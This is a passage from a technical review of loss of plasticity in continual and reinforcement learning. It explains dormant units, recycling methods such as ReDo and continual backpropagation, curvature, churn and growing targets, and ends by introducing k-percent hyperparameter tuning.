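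CReLU doubles a layer's outputs and therefore the number of weights in the next layer, so the improvement might have come from a larger network. Abbas and colleagues therefore also tested a version with half as many weighted sums per layer. The table shows the effect on the connection between two layers that would each have 512 ReLU units.

| Version | Weighted sums per layer | Outputs per layer | Weights between the layers |
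|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 512 | 512 | 262,144 |
| CReLU, same number of sums | 512 | 1,024 | 524,288 |
| CReLU, same number of outputs | 256 | 512 | 131,072 |

The smaller CReLU network scored worse than the larger one, but both kept their plasticity, so extra weights cannot explain the preserved plasticity. ReLU and CReLU agents performed about equally well when trained on a single game for 100 million frames, so CReLU is not simply better at Atari either.

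CReLU did not prevent forgetting. Each time the agent returned to a game, it had to learn the game again, and in most games it fell further and further behind an agent that had played that game without interruption.

### Why units become dormant

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily in DQN, in SAC and in a version of DrQ for Atari. They then separated two possible causes, changes in the inputs and changes in the targets.

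In a supervised test, they trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. They also trained agents on a fixed set of recorded Atari experience, so the inputs could not change as the policy improved. Dormant units still accumulated with ordinary moving targets, but their number fell with fixed random targets. Changing targets seem to matter more than changing inputs, at least in these tests.

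Taking more gradient steps on the same amount of experience also produced more dormant units. Most dormant units stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect DQN's scores.

Sokar and colleagues tested whether a network with many dormant units learns worse. They took one from a DQN that had made one gradient step per environment step for 40 million frames, and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a successful agent. It got worse during this training, while a new network kept improving. This is a clear loss of plasticity, but dormancy is only one possible cause, because the old network may also have had larger weights or more redundant features.

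### Recycling dormant units with ReDo

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, gives dormant units new weights while the rest of the network stays as it is. After every 1,000 gradient steps, it makes these changes:

1. It calculates every unit's dormancy score from a batch of stored transitions.
2. It selects all units at or below the threshold, usually 0.1.
3. It gives them new random incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
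4. It sets their outgoing weights to zero.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero keeps the new units from immediately affecting the network's predictions. The incoming weights get no gradient at first, because their gradient depends on the outgoing weights. But the outgoing weights do get a gradient if the unit responds to some inputs, and once they are no longer zero, the incoming weights can learn too. Random outgoing weights led to lower scores, because they changed the network's output at every reset.

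In tests on 17 Atari games, standard DQN's performance collapsed when it took more gradient steps per environment step. ReDo prevented the collapse and let the agent benefit from the extra gradient steps. At one gradient step per environment step, ReDo also did better than weight decay or periodic resets of a whole layer. Reducing the learning rate to a quarter helped DQN, but less than ReDo did. Making DQN's layers two or four times as wide helped only slightly, and about the same percentage of units became dormant.

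The choice of units was important. When Sokar and colleagues recycled random units or the most active ones instead, performance collapsed.

These results come mostly from runs of 10 million frames on one game at a time, so they don't show whether ReDo would keep an agent learning through many changes of game. The benefits were also smaller on simulated robots. With networks of the usual size, SAC performed about as well with ReDo as without it. With half-width networks on the ant robot, ReDo raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472, but the results varied so much across five runs that the difference is uncertain.

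ReDo's effect on rank was also modest. In the Atari game Demon Attack, it raised the effective rank of DQN's last hidden layer, which has 512 units, from 449 to 471. Standard DQN therefore still had most of its feature variety after 10 million frames.

Preventing the gradient from reaching exactly zero did not solve the problem. Sokar and colleagues replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, using a slope of 0.01 for negative sums. This slightly reduced the number of dormant units, but performance still dropped unless they also used ReDo. With that slope, the gradient is 100 times weaker for negative sums than for positive ones. CReLU has no such weak side, which may be one reason it works better, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

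### Replacing the least useful units with continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which replaces units a few at a time throughout training. It judges a unit by its effect on the next layer as well as its activity. The utility $u$ of a unit with output $h$ and outgoing weights $v_k$ is a running average:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |v_k|$$

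This can lead to a different choice from ReDo's, as an invented layer of two units shows.

| Unit | Average output | Total size of outgoing weights | Dormancy score | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.1, ReDo would replace unit B because its output is weak. Continual backpropagation would replace unit A first because its outgoing weights are so small that it barely affects the next layer.

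After each gradient update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates its utility.
2. It counts the mature units, meaning those older than a protection period $m$.
3. It multiplies this count by the replacement rate $\rho$ and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.

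A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and an age of zero. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the protection period the algorithm would replace it again before it had learned anything. With 512 mature units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the running count of units to replace grows by 0.00512 per update, so the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates. This pace does not depend on how many units are dormant, whereas ReDo may recycle many units at once or none.

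Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation on a long series of tasks, each of which required a network to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy reached up to 88 percent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen close to or below that of a linear model. With continual backpropagation, the network kept its plasticity for all 5,000 tasks and had the best results of the methods they tested. They chose the settings for each method that gave the highest average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, so the results do not show how well anyone could have chosen those settings in advance.

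In the experiment that added five CIFAR-100 classes at a time, continual backpropagation prevented the late loss of accuracy. The network reached 76 percent accuracy across all 100 classes and had almost no dead units.

On the ant robot with constant friction, PPO with continual backpropagation kept improving for 50 million steps, while standard PPO collapsed. Dohare and colleagues added a light L2 penalty because continual backpropagation was highly sensitive to its settings without one. Even with the penalty, results depended on the replacement rate. An L2 penalty alone prevented the decline only when it was ten times as strong, and the agent then learned only a mediocre policy. The robot results are weaker evidence about units than the image results, because Grieco and colleagues found that the amount of exploration could explain why several remedies worked on this task.

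The two recycling methods have not been compared thoroughly. In a comparison they describe as preliminary, Dohare and colleagues tried 15 combinations of ReDo's settings on the ant robot. The best combination did much better than standard PPO, but its performance still declined, and it did worse than an L2 penalty alone. When Sokar and colleagues recycled units in DQN on a fixed schedule, choosing them by utility worked about as well as choosing them by dormancy score. How usefulness is measured may therefore matter less than when units are replaced, or PPO may need a different approach from DQN.

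Resetting a whole unit can discard useful connections along with useless ones. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2026) proposes resetting only the least useful individual weights, and compares this with ReDo and continual backpropagation.

Adding a source of randomness to gradient descent is one effective way to maintain plasticity, but it does not appear to be necessary in every case. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires it, yet in their own ImageNet experiment, a network with an L2 penalty and no added randomness kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Rainbow with CReLU also kept its plasticity for as long as Abbas and colleagues tested it, without replacing any units.

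### Rank loss and shrinking gradients

Gradients can also shrink when every unit is healthy. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that separates this problem from the loss of rank.

Their analysis of rank uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one input affects the prediction for another. Each entry is the product of two gradients:

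$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

If two inputs have identical gradients, any small step changes both predictions by the same amount, so the network cannot raise one and lower the other. The matrix then has less than full rank. Dead units add nothing to these gradients, and copied units add only duplicates. In a sufficiently large network, random starting weights give the matrix full rank with probability 1. Wu and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds when the network starts from weights trained on earlier targets. This shows that rank can fall, but not how often or how far.

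Their second argument concerns an agent that never deletes anything from its replay buffer and, after each episode, fits its network perfectly to all the stored data. Before episode $k$, the gradient over the old data is therefore zero. The new episode makes up only $1/k$ of the buffer, so it contributes only $1/k$ of its own gradient, or one thousandth by episode 1,000.

The full formula has a second term for the change in the targets. Wu and colleagues remove it by setting the value after the end of an episode to zero. This is correct for the last step, where the target is just the reward. At earlier steps, the target includes an estimate of future rewards, and changes in that estimate may produce large gradients. The proof therefore doesn't show that the whole gradient shrinks as $1/k$ in an agent like DQN. DQN's buffer also has a fixed size, so the share of new data stops falling once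 the buffer is full.

In the theory, the gradient is small because the network already fits nearly all its data, and such a network might still learn a probe task well. This also differs from Rainbow, where Abbas and colleagues saw gradients shrink despite a large error.

The proposed remedy, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent transitions from the buffer more often. Despite its name, it doesn't change the network's weights. It gives each transition a sampling weight based on its age:

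$$w_i = \max\Big(w_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls, $w_{\min}$ is its lowest value, and $p_i$ is the probability of drawing the transition. If a full buffer holds a million transitions, $T$ is a million steps and $w_{\min}$ is 0.1, the newest transition is ten times as likely to appear in a batch as the oldest, and about twice as likely as it would be with uniform sampling.

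Wu and colleagues tested the method with three agents: SAC; TD3, another agent for continuous control; and Double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates values less. On simulated robots and three Atari games, they report improvements of 13.7 to 30.1 percent in interquartile mean scores. On a task where a simulated human has to run, the gain was largest with five updates per environment step. Favouring old transitions instead shrank the gradients and lowered scores.

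The results show that recent data is useful, but they are weaker evidence about plasticity. Wu and colleagues measured plasticity by gradient sparsity rather than with probe tasks. Recent transitions also come from policies close to the current one, so they may improve the value estimates that matter most to the agent even if the network's ability to learn stays the same. The method worked best with Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds a little noise to them. This fits the idea that the two methods address different problems.

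### Loss of plasticity with few dead units

Dead units and low rank cannot account for every loss of plasticity. In the shuffled-pixel experiment, Dohare and colleagues tested Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. A network trained with a dropout probability of 0.1 lost more plasticity than one with ordinary training, even though the two networks had similar shares of dead units, effective ranks and weight sizes.

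In the same experiment, the network trained with Shrink and Perturb kept nearly all its plasticity, although many of its units were dead and its effective rank was lower than with ordinary training. Someone who watched only these two measures would have missed the additional damage from Dropout and wrongly expected Shrink and Perturb to perform poorly. Lyle and colleagues likewise found cases of plasticity loss that neither dead units nor feature rank could explain.

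## Which causes survive testing: curvature, interference and growing targets

Large weights, inactive units and low rank accompany loss of plasticity in some experiments but not in others. Curvature and conflicts between gradients, which both describe how the training error responds when the weights change, explain more of the cases, although much of the evidence is still correlational. Very large training targets can also damage a network, which matters for agents such as DQN because their targets grow as they learn.

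### Correlations that change sign

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents in their small image-based environments, varying the reward rule, the images, the optimiser and the random seed. During training, they measured each network's plasticity on probe tasks and recorded the size of its weights, the rank of its weight matrices, the rank of its features and the number of inactive units.

Each of the four statistics correlated with plasticity in opposite directions in different environments. Larger weights went with more loss of plasticity when the images came from CIFAR-10, but with slightly less when they came from MNIST. The direction of the correlation also depended on the images for weight rank, and on the reward rule for feature rank and inactive units. All the correlations were weak, and many environments showed none. Lyle and colleagues argue that a real cause should correlate with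 plasticity in the same direction everywhere, so they reject all four as causes.

That rule is too strict. A cause may act only under certain conditions, and a second cause can hide its effect, as in this invented example:

| Invented network | Weight norm | Active units | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | Nearly all | 0.05 |
| Trained, large weights | 30 | Nearly all | 0.20 |
| Trained, mostly dead | 15 | Few | 0.45 |

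Of the two trained networks, the one with larger weights has the lower error, even though weight growth is what damaged it.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a similar effect in real networks. They trained several kinds of network for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images whose random labels kept changing. In networks with normalisation layers, performance on new labels fell smoothly as the weights grew. In networks without these layers, the weights grew quickly and then levelled off, because saturated units no longer passed back the gradients needed for further growth. Weight growth can therefore cause plasticity loss even if the worst networks don't have the largest weights. The earlier rescaling experiment is more direct evidence, because shrinking a normalised network's weights kept it learning as well as a new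 one.

The 128 agents still show that none of the four statistics is a reliable general measure of plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing only the activation function in their task with shuffled MNIST labels, over 30 runs. Leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity while their updates grew, so shrinking updates cannot be the general explanation. Tanh networks kept their plasticity while their feature rank fell. The researchers also added a penalty to the training loss of a leaky ReLU network to raise its feature rank. Its error still increased between the fifth and tenth tasks, even as the rank rose.

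### Sharpness and interference

A network can also be hard to train because of the shape of the error surface around its current weights. The Hessian describes this shape. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $\ell$ with respect to every pair of weights:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

Each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the curvature in one direction, and the largest, $\lambda_1$, is called the sharpness. On a bowl-shaped surface, plain gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda_1$. When curvature rose from 1 to 9 in the two-weight network described earlier, this limit fell from 2 to 0.22, so a learning rate of 0.5 stopped working.

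A second matrix compares the gradients that different training examples produce. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, its entries are

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

An entry near 1 means a step that helps one example also helps the other. A negative entry means the examples interfere. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of −0.8, so a step of length 0.1 that reduces the first error by 0.1 raises the second by about 0.08.

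To test whether training itself makes these properties worse, Lyle and colleagues started two networks from the same random weights. They trained one by gradient descent on a DQN-style objective with changing targets, and moved the other's weights in random directions by steps of the same length. At intervals, they measured how easily each network could shift its current outputs by random amounts.

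Sharpness increased in both networks, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent. Only the network trained by gradient descent developed negative interference. Gradient descent can therefore leave a network less ready for a new task than random changes of the same size would.

However, the experiment matched the length of each step, not the total distance travelled. After 10,000 random steps, a network with many weights would typically be only about 100 step lengths from its starting point, because the steps go in unrelated directions. Gradient steps often point in similar directions and can move the weights much further, so distance may explain part of the difference.

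The learning curves on the probe tasks show that networks copied late in training reduced their error more slowly than networks copied early, but did not level off at a higher error. The measured loss of plasticity might therefore have been smaller if the probes had run for more than 2,000 steps. The late networks' progress was also more erratic, and a step sometimes raised the error on the batch it was computed on.

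### Directions that learn too slowly

Sharpness measures curvature only in the most curved direction. Lewandowski and colleagues measure how many directions have meaningful curvature at the start of each new task, by applying the 99 percent count from the last section to the Hessian's singular values. Across their MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tasks, this number fell when networks lost plasticity. Penalties that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature. One of these, proposed by Lewandowski and colleagues, keeps the overall distribution of weights close to its initial shape.

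The count is relative, so a single growing eigenvalue can lower it. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives a count of 4. If the largest grows to 1,000, the count drops to 1, although the other three directions have not changed. But the highest stable learning rate falls from 0.5 to 0.002, and at that rate the other directions learn 250 times more slowly.

The full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate its rank from the gradients on a sample of examples. When those gradients become more alike, the estimated rank falls. Their evidence about lost curvature therefore overlaps with the evidence about interference.

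Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, connect the number of useful directions to the training time available. In a simplified network, where each ReLU unit stays on or off for the same inputs throughout training, they split the error into independent parts. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, a part with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ after $K$ steps. To shrink it to a fraction $\gamma$ of its starting size, the eigenvalue must be at least about

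$$\epsilon = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta K}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, removing 99 percent of the error along a direction requires an eigenvalue of about 0.46. An eigenvalue of 0.01 would leave about 90 percent of the error. With ten times as many steps, the required eigenvalue falls to about 0.046. Whether a direction can be learned in time therefore depends on the number of training steps, which fits the finding that damaged networks learned the probe tasks slowly rather than not at all.

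Prakash and colleagues use "spectral collapse" to mean a sharp fall in the number of directions with curvature above the threshold. In a network trained to distinguish a new pair of ImageNet classes in each task, many directions had noticeable curvature at task 50, but only a few did by task 300. Accuracy was lower when fewer directions had noticeable curvature.

They also prove that, in an extremely wide version of their simplified network, shuffling the pixels of MNIST images does not change the matrix that governs learning. A new shuffle is therefore no harder to learn in itself, and any collapse must come from earlier training. The proof doesn't identify what in that training causes the collapse.

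### Unintended changes to other predictions

Every update changes predictions for inputs outside the training batch. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, study these changes, known as churn. For an input $\bar x$ outside the batch, an update from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$ causes churn of

$$f_{\theta'}(\bar x) - f_\theta(\bar x) \approx \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\bar x)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

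If an update moves the weights by (0.1, 0), a prediction with gradient (0.9, 0.4) rises by 0.09, and one with gradient (0.1, 0.9) rises by 0.01. Some churn is useful because it lets a network apply what it learns to new inputs. It becomes a problem when an update changes many unrelated predictions.

Tang and colleagues found that churn increased as agents lost plasticity over a series of tasks. They link the two through the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of gradient products from the last section. As the kernel's rank falls, the gradients for different inputs become more alike, so each update changes the predictions for more inputs.

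Tang and colleagues' remedy, C-CHAIN, draws a second batch at each update and penalises changes to the network's predictions on that batch. It improved performance and beat other methods in most of 24 continual learning environments, including simple control problems, simulated robots and video games. According to their analysis, C-CHAIN both makes the gradients less alike and adjusts the step size. The scores alone don't measure how much each effect contributed, and Tang and colleagues say the underlying causes of plasticity loss remain largely unknown.

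### Large and growing targets

One source of poor curvature in DQN is the size of its targets. In the simplest environment used for the 128 agents, naming an image correctly earns a reward of 1, and the next image is random. With a discount factor of 0.99, the targets eventually reach 100 for the correct action and 99 for every wrong one. The network must represent a large number that is the same for every image, plus a difference of 1 that depends on the image. The shared number starts near zero and grows with each refresh of the target network.

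In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues tested whether large targets damage a network's ability to learn even when the targets don't change. They gave MNIST images random numerical targets, added the same constant to all of them, and trained a network on this fixed task. They then gave the network new random targets, with either the same constant or none. The larger the original constant, the worse the network learned the new targets. Layer normalisation reduced the damage but did not remove it, particularly when the new targets had no added constant.

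This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers set the size of the targets and the damage grew with it. It also means that a network can lose plasticity even if its targets don't keep changing during training. In the earlier DQN experiments, the growing average of the targets may have mattered more than their changing.

The network appears to store the large constant in a single direction of its features, which becomes much larger than the others. Suppose a layer's outputs share a component of size 100 but differ by only 1 from input to input. For the next layer's weights, curvature is about 10,000 times greater in the shared direction than in the directions that distinguish inputs. A learning rate low enough for the shared direction is far too low to learn from the differences.

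The "two-hot" method can avoid this by representing each value as a probability split between two points on a fixed grid. A target of 2.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on the value 2 and 0.3 on the value 3. The network can then represent 100 without large outputs.

In the image-naming environment, the two-hot method appeared to eliminate the loss of plasticity at a discount factor of 0.99. It failed at a discount factor of 0, where the targets are the immediate rewards. The network's predictions became so confident that the error jumped when the task changed. Spreading a little probability over the whole grid reduced this problem.

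### Several causes with similar effects

Sudden changes can damage a network even when the targets are not large numbers. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 images and replaced between 1 and 100 percent of the labels at a time, with the same total number of replacements. Replacing 1 percent at a time did little harm, but 10 percent caused a much faster decline. Liu and Mou later wrote that existing research assumed abrupt changes, although this experiment had already varied how abrupt they were. They added that blending an old task into a new one could protect a network even when the real change is abrupt.

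Lyle and colleagues looked more closely at what happens just after the labels change. While the network unlearns its confident old predictions, the updates to a unit's incoming weights often push its summed input in the same direction for every image. Some ReLU units end up with only negative sums and die, while others end up with only positive sums and just pass their input through.

These "zombie" units still receive gradients, so a check for dead units would miss them. But a ReLU unit is useful because it responds to some inputs and not others. If every unit always passes its input through, the network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has.

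Different causes can have similar effects on a network. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on large targets with two that had memorised changing labels, one with ReLU units and one with leaky ReLU units. In all three, the gradients for different inputs had become abnormally similar. Measuring this similarity may help researchers detect the damage, but not identify its cause. A network may need several protections at once, because a remedy for one cause can fail to address another.

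### Which remedies worked

Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared remedies on four kinds of network, from a simple multilayer network to a small transformer. Layer normalisation, resetting the last layer and two-hot outputs improved plasticity, while weight decay and Shrink and Perturb did not. However, two-hot outputs needed very different optimiser settings and sometimes made the learned policy less stable.

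The weaker remedies may have failed because the researchers tried only one strength of weight decay, 0.00001, and did not tune each method extensively. Shrink and Perturb also rescales a network's numerical predictions, which is a disadvantage when those predictions are value estimates. It worked better with two-hot outputs. In the earlier shuffled-pixel classification experiment, it preserved nearly all of the network's plasticity.

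Making networks wider reduced the loss of plasticity but did not always eliminate it. In some of these simple tasks, the loss persisted even in the largest convolutional network (the usual type for images) that a single GPU could hold. Width seems to help most when the network suits the task and has ample capacity to fit the data.

The Atari test of layer normalisation described earlier used Double DQN, with three runs for each of the 57 games and no retuning. The replay buffer held 100,000 transitions, a tenth as many as in the original DQN. Lyle and colleagues say they cannot definitively attribute the higher scores to better plasticity. Layer normalisation has other effects that could also raise scores.

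The internal measurements from these games are mixed. In many of the games with large improvements, the standard network had very similar gradients or a badly conditioned Hessian. In Freeway, gradients were more distinct in every run that learned and stayed similar in the runs that failed. But in several games, the gradients were most similar at the start of training and became more distinct later, the opposite of a gradual decline. Lyle and colleagues also found no obvious relationship between the Hessian's eigenvalues and an agent's performance, but they published the eigenvalues for only one run per game.

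*Disentangling the Causes* combines layer normalisation with an L2 penalty to guard against two causes. Across 20 successive tasks made from CIFAR-10 images, networks with both remedies tended to become more accurate. Lyle and colleagues also tested alternatives, including Shampoo, an optimiser that takes curvature into account, but none was consistently better.

The combination of layer normalisation and L2 penalties did not transfer directly to Atari, where the penalties interfered with learning. With layer normalisation alone, Rainbow and C51 improved modestly over 57 games. SAC improved on almost all the simulated robot tasks, with the largest gains on those with a simulated human. Among agents that learn only from fresh data, Juliani and Ash found that "regenerative" methods, which include the penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values, helped consistently.

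Prakash and colleagues compared a different combination, an L2 penalty plus a reward for high feature rank, against six alternatives. Their four tests were shuffled MNIST pixels, pairs of ImageNet classes, a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes and the ant robot with changing friction.

| Method | Tests in which it failed to preserve plasticity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All four |
| Reward for feature rank alone | All four |
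| L2 penalty alone | ImageNet pairs |
| Layer normalisation and L2 penalty | Shuffled pixels |
| Continual backpropagation | CIFAR-100 |
| Limit on each layer's singular values | CIFAR-100 |
| L2 penalty and reward for feature rank | None |

Feature rank is not enough on its own, but it can help alongside an L2 penalty. Layer normalisation with an L2 penalty failed, so this combination, which *Disentangling the Causes* recommends, does not always work.

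Two other results in the table conflict with those of Dohare and colleagues, who succeeded with an L2 penalty on the ImageNet pairs and with continual backpropagation on CIFAR-100. Differences in settings or in how each group judged success may explain the disagreement. A failure in one study is weak evidence that a remedy doesn't work.

### Predicting whether a network can learn

If a measurement captures the cause of plasticity loss, it should predict which networks will learn a new task well. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that high rank does not guarantee any learning. In one example, a network's features distinguish 98 of 100 inputs perfectly but are zero for the other two, so their effective rank is 98. If the new task requires changes only for those two inputs and the output weights are zero, every gradient is zero and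 the network cannot learn the task.

They propose a measure called optimisation readiness, which uses the gradient on the new task. If $g$ is the average gradient, $L$ the current loss and $V$ the variance of the gradient between batches, it is

$$\text{readiness} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+V}$$

The first factor divides the squared size of the gradient by the remaining error, and the second is the share of the signal that isn't noise. With $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 4$, $L = 2$ and $V = 12$, the readiness is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the error surface is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, readiness sets a minimum for the average relative improvement from one step.

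Wang and colleagues saved copies of small networks throughout training on two problems from Dohare and colleagues: the prediction task with slowly flipping bits and the MNIST task with shuffled pixels. They checked how often each measurement correctly predicted which of two copies would improve more in 100 steps on a new task. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measurement | Flipping bits | Shuffled pixels |
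|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Rank of the neural tangent kernel | 77.9% | Not tested |
| Rank of the Hessian | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

The share of active units predicted better than guessing on one problem and worse than guessing on the other. The correlations among the 128 agents reversed in a similar way. The rank of the Hessian was a useful predictor on both problems, but it was less accurate than feature rank on the shuffled pixels. This counts against lost curvature as a complete explanation, although the researchers had to estimate the Hessian's rank on the shuffled pixels.

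Optimisation readiness has an advantage over most of the other measurements because it uses the new task's labels. In another test, on images of clothing, the squared size of the gradient alone was 96.5 percent accurate over one step, compared with 97.1 percent for the full measure. Readiness is therefore a good short-term forecast, but it does not explain why a network's gradient has become weak. Wang and colleagues tested only supervised learning, so the value of readiness for agents such as DQN is still unknown.

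The networks also learned fastest some time after training began, perhaps because early tasks had taught them something useful for later ones. A network can therefore lose much of its best learning speed before it learns more slowly than a new one, which is the usual threshold for loss of plasticity.

### When the problem lies outside the network

In PPO, curvature can worsen as the agent's actions become less random. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, sharpness grows at least in proportion to 1/σ² as the amount of randomness, σ, approaches zero. Measurements on a simulated robot arm roughly matched this prediction. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, sharpness rises about a hundredfold, even if the network has not deteriorated.

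They also prove that σ limits the rank of the Hessian, but the limit may have little practical effect. The limit equals the number of action dimensions times the batch size. For the robot arm, with seven joints and 24,576 samples per batch, it is 172,032, which may be more than the number of weights in a small policy network.

In the earlier ant-robot experiment, scaling the learning rate by σ² compensated for the sharpness and prevented the collapse but did not restore full performance, so high sharpness is only part of the problem.

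Random actions also affected the comparison between remedies. When Grieco and colleagues tested the final policies without randomness, continual backpropagation scored 20 percent below PPO with an L2 penalty. Dohare and colleagues had found the opposite order when testing the same methods with random actions. A remedy's apparent advantage may therefore come partly from how it changes exploration.

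Noise in the environment makes causes harder to separate. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested SAC on three robot tasks with noisy observations or actions, running each setting five times. To measure plasticity, they trained each network to shift its current predictions by random amounts and recorded the share of the error that training removed. With this method, every network starts with about the same error, however large its predictions are.

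Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and the advantage grew as the observations became noisier, as would be expected if noise made plasticity loss more harmful. However, the advantage did not grow with noise in the actions, and resets did not improve the final score on the easiest task. In easier settings, noise sometimes helped preserve plasticity.

Unstable targets were the main problem in the hardest noisy settings, where value estimates diverged, often early in training. This divergence can also reduce plasticity, because it produces very large targets, which can damage a network. But restoring plasticity alone may not help if the agent keeps producing bad targets.

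Combining remedies did not always help. With noisy observations, resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every noise level, but with noisy actions the combination did better.

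## Choosing settings from a small part of the run

Mitigations, which are changes to a standard agent meant to preserve plasticity, add settings of their own, such as the strength of a penalty or the interval between resets. Nobody can test every candidate setting over the whole life of a deployed agent, so Mesbahi and colleagues propose choosing settings from only the first few percent of a run. In their experiments, DQN and SAC with settings chosen this way often learned quickly, then performed poorly for most of the run. Mitigations often helped, but the best one differed between environments.

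### The argument against lifetime tuning

Lifetime tuning means testing every candidate setting over the full length of the reported run. On Atari, a researcher with a new exploration method would try each setting for 200 million frames, then report the best one's score over the same number of frames. The researcher therefore chooses after seeing how each setting performs over the whole run, even though the agent has no advance information about when the run will end or what will change during it.

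Mesbahi and colleagues contrast this with an agent that controls a water treatment plant. Its designer might have limited time to compare settings at the plant. The agent then has to keep learning with the settings she chose, for an unknown period and through changes she can't foresee. She can't go back and choose a lower learning rate after seeing how the third year turned out.

The choice matters because DQN can learn very differently depending on its settings. Some combinations make it learn slowly and average out noise, while others make it react quickly to new data. Mesbahi and colleagues consider choosing the settings almost the same as choosing the algorithm. If a test environment barely changes, lifetime tuning can find settings that exploit this, and the resulting score is weak evidence of how well the agent adapts.

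This argument is about what a reported score means. It doesn't imply that default settings are bad, because a designer can use them without testing anything on the run.

### K-percent tuning step by step

For a run of $n$ steps and a tuning budget of $k$ percent, the procedure is:

1. List the candidate combinations of settings.
2. Run each candidate from scratch for $\lfloor 0.01kn \rfloor$ steps, with several random seeds.
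3. Score the candidates on these short runs and select the best.
4. Fix its settings, start new agents with them, and report how those agents perform over all $n$ steps.

With a run of 10 million steps and $k = 1$, each candidate gets 100,000 steps. The agents in the last step of the procedure inherit only the settings, not the weights or stored experience.

Step 3 needs a selection rule, and Mesbahi and colleagues compare three:

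- **Area under the curve:** the best average performance over the whole tuning window.
- **Final 10 percent:** the best average performance over the last tenth of the window.
- **Best worst seed:** the best performance by a candidate's least successful seed.

These rules can lead to different choices. In the invented example below, each candidate has two seeds, and the best-worst rule uses the average over the whole window.

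| Invented candidate | Whole window, seeds 1 and 2 | Last tenth, seeds 1 and 2 | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.60 | Area under the curve |
| B | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.75 | Final 10 percent |
| C | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.70 | Best worst seed |

Candidate A has the highest average over the window, B ends highest, and C's worst seed performs better than A's or B's. Some of the experiments also use a fourth rule, based on the worst seed's performance in the last tenth, which would select B.

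The budget limits how far into the run the designer can see, but not how much experience she uses in total across trials. For the Catch game described below, the listed values of seven DQN settings give 960 combinations. Testing them all with ten seeds for 100,000 steps each would take 960 million steps, as many as 96 full runs. A real plant could not restart its first few weeks thousands of times. Mesbahi and colleagues avoid this problem by presenting k-percent tuning as a way to evaluate algorithms, not to choose settings for real deployments.

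They ran four main experiments:

| Experiment | Full run, in steps | Tuning window, in steps | What changes in the environment | Seeds for tuning and for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN in Non-stationary Catch | 10 million | 100,000 | Two entries of the observation swap every 10,000 steps | 10 and 10 |
| DQN in Continuing Cart-pole | 10 million | 100,000 | Nothing | 10 and 10 |
| DQN in Jelly Bean World | 1.5 million | 300,000 | Some rewards swap every 150,000 steps | 5 and 10 |
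| SAC on a four-legged robot | 1 million | 10,000, after 10,000 random steps | The task switches from walking to running halfway through | 3 and 10 |

### Catch and the higher learning rate

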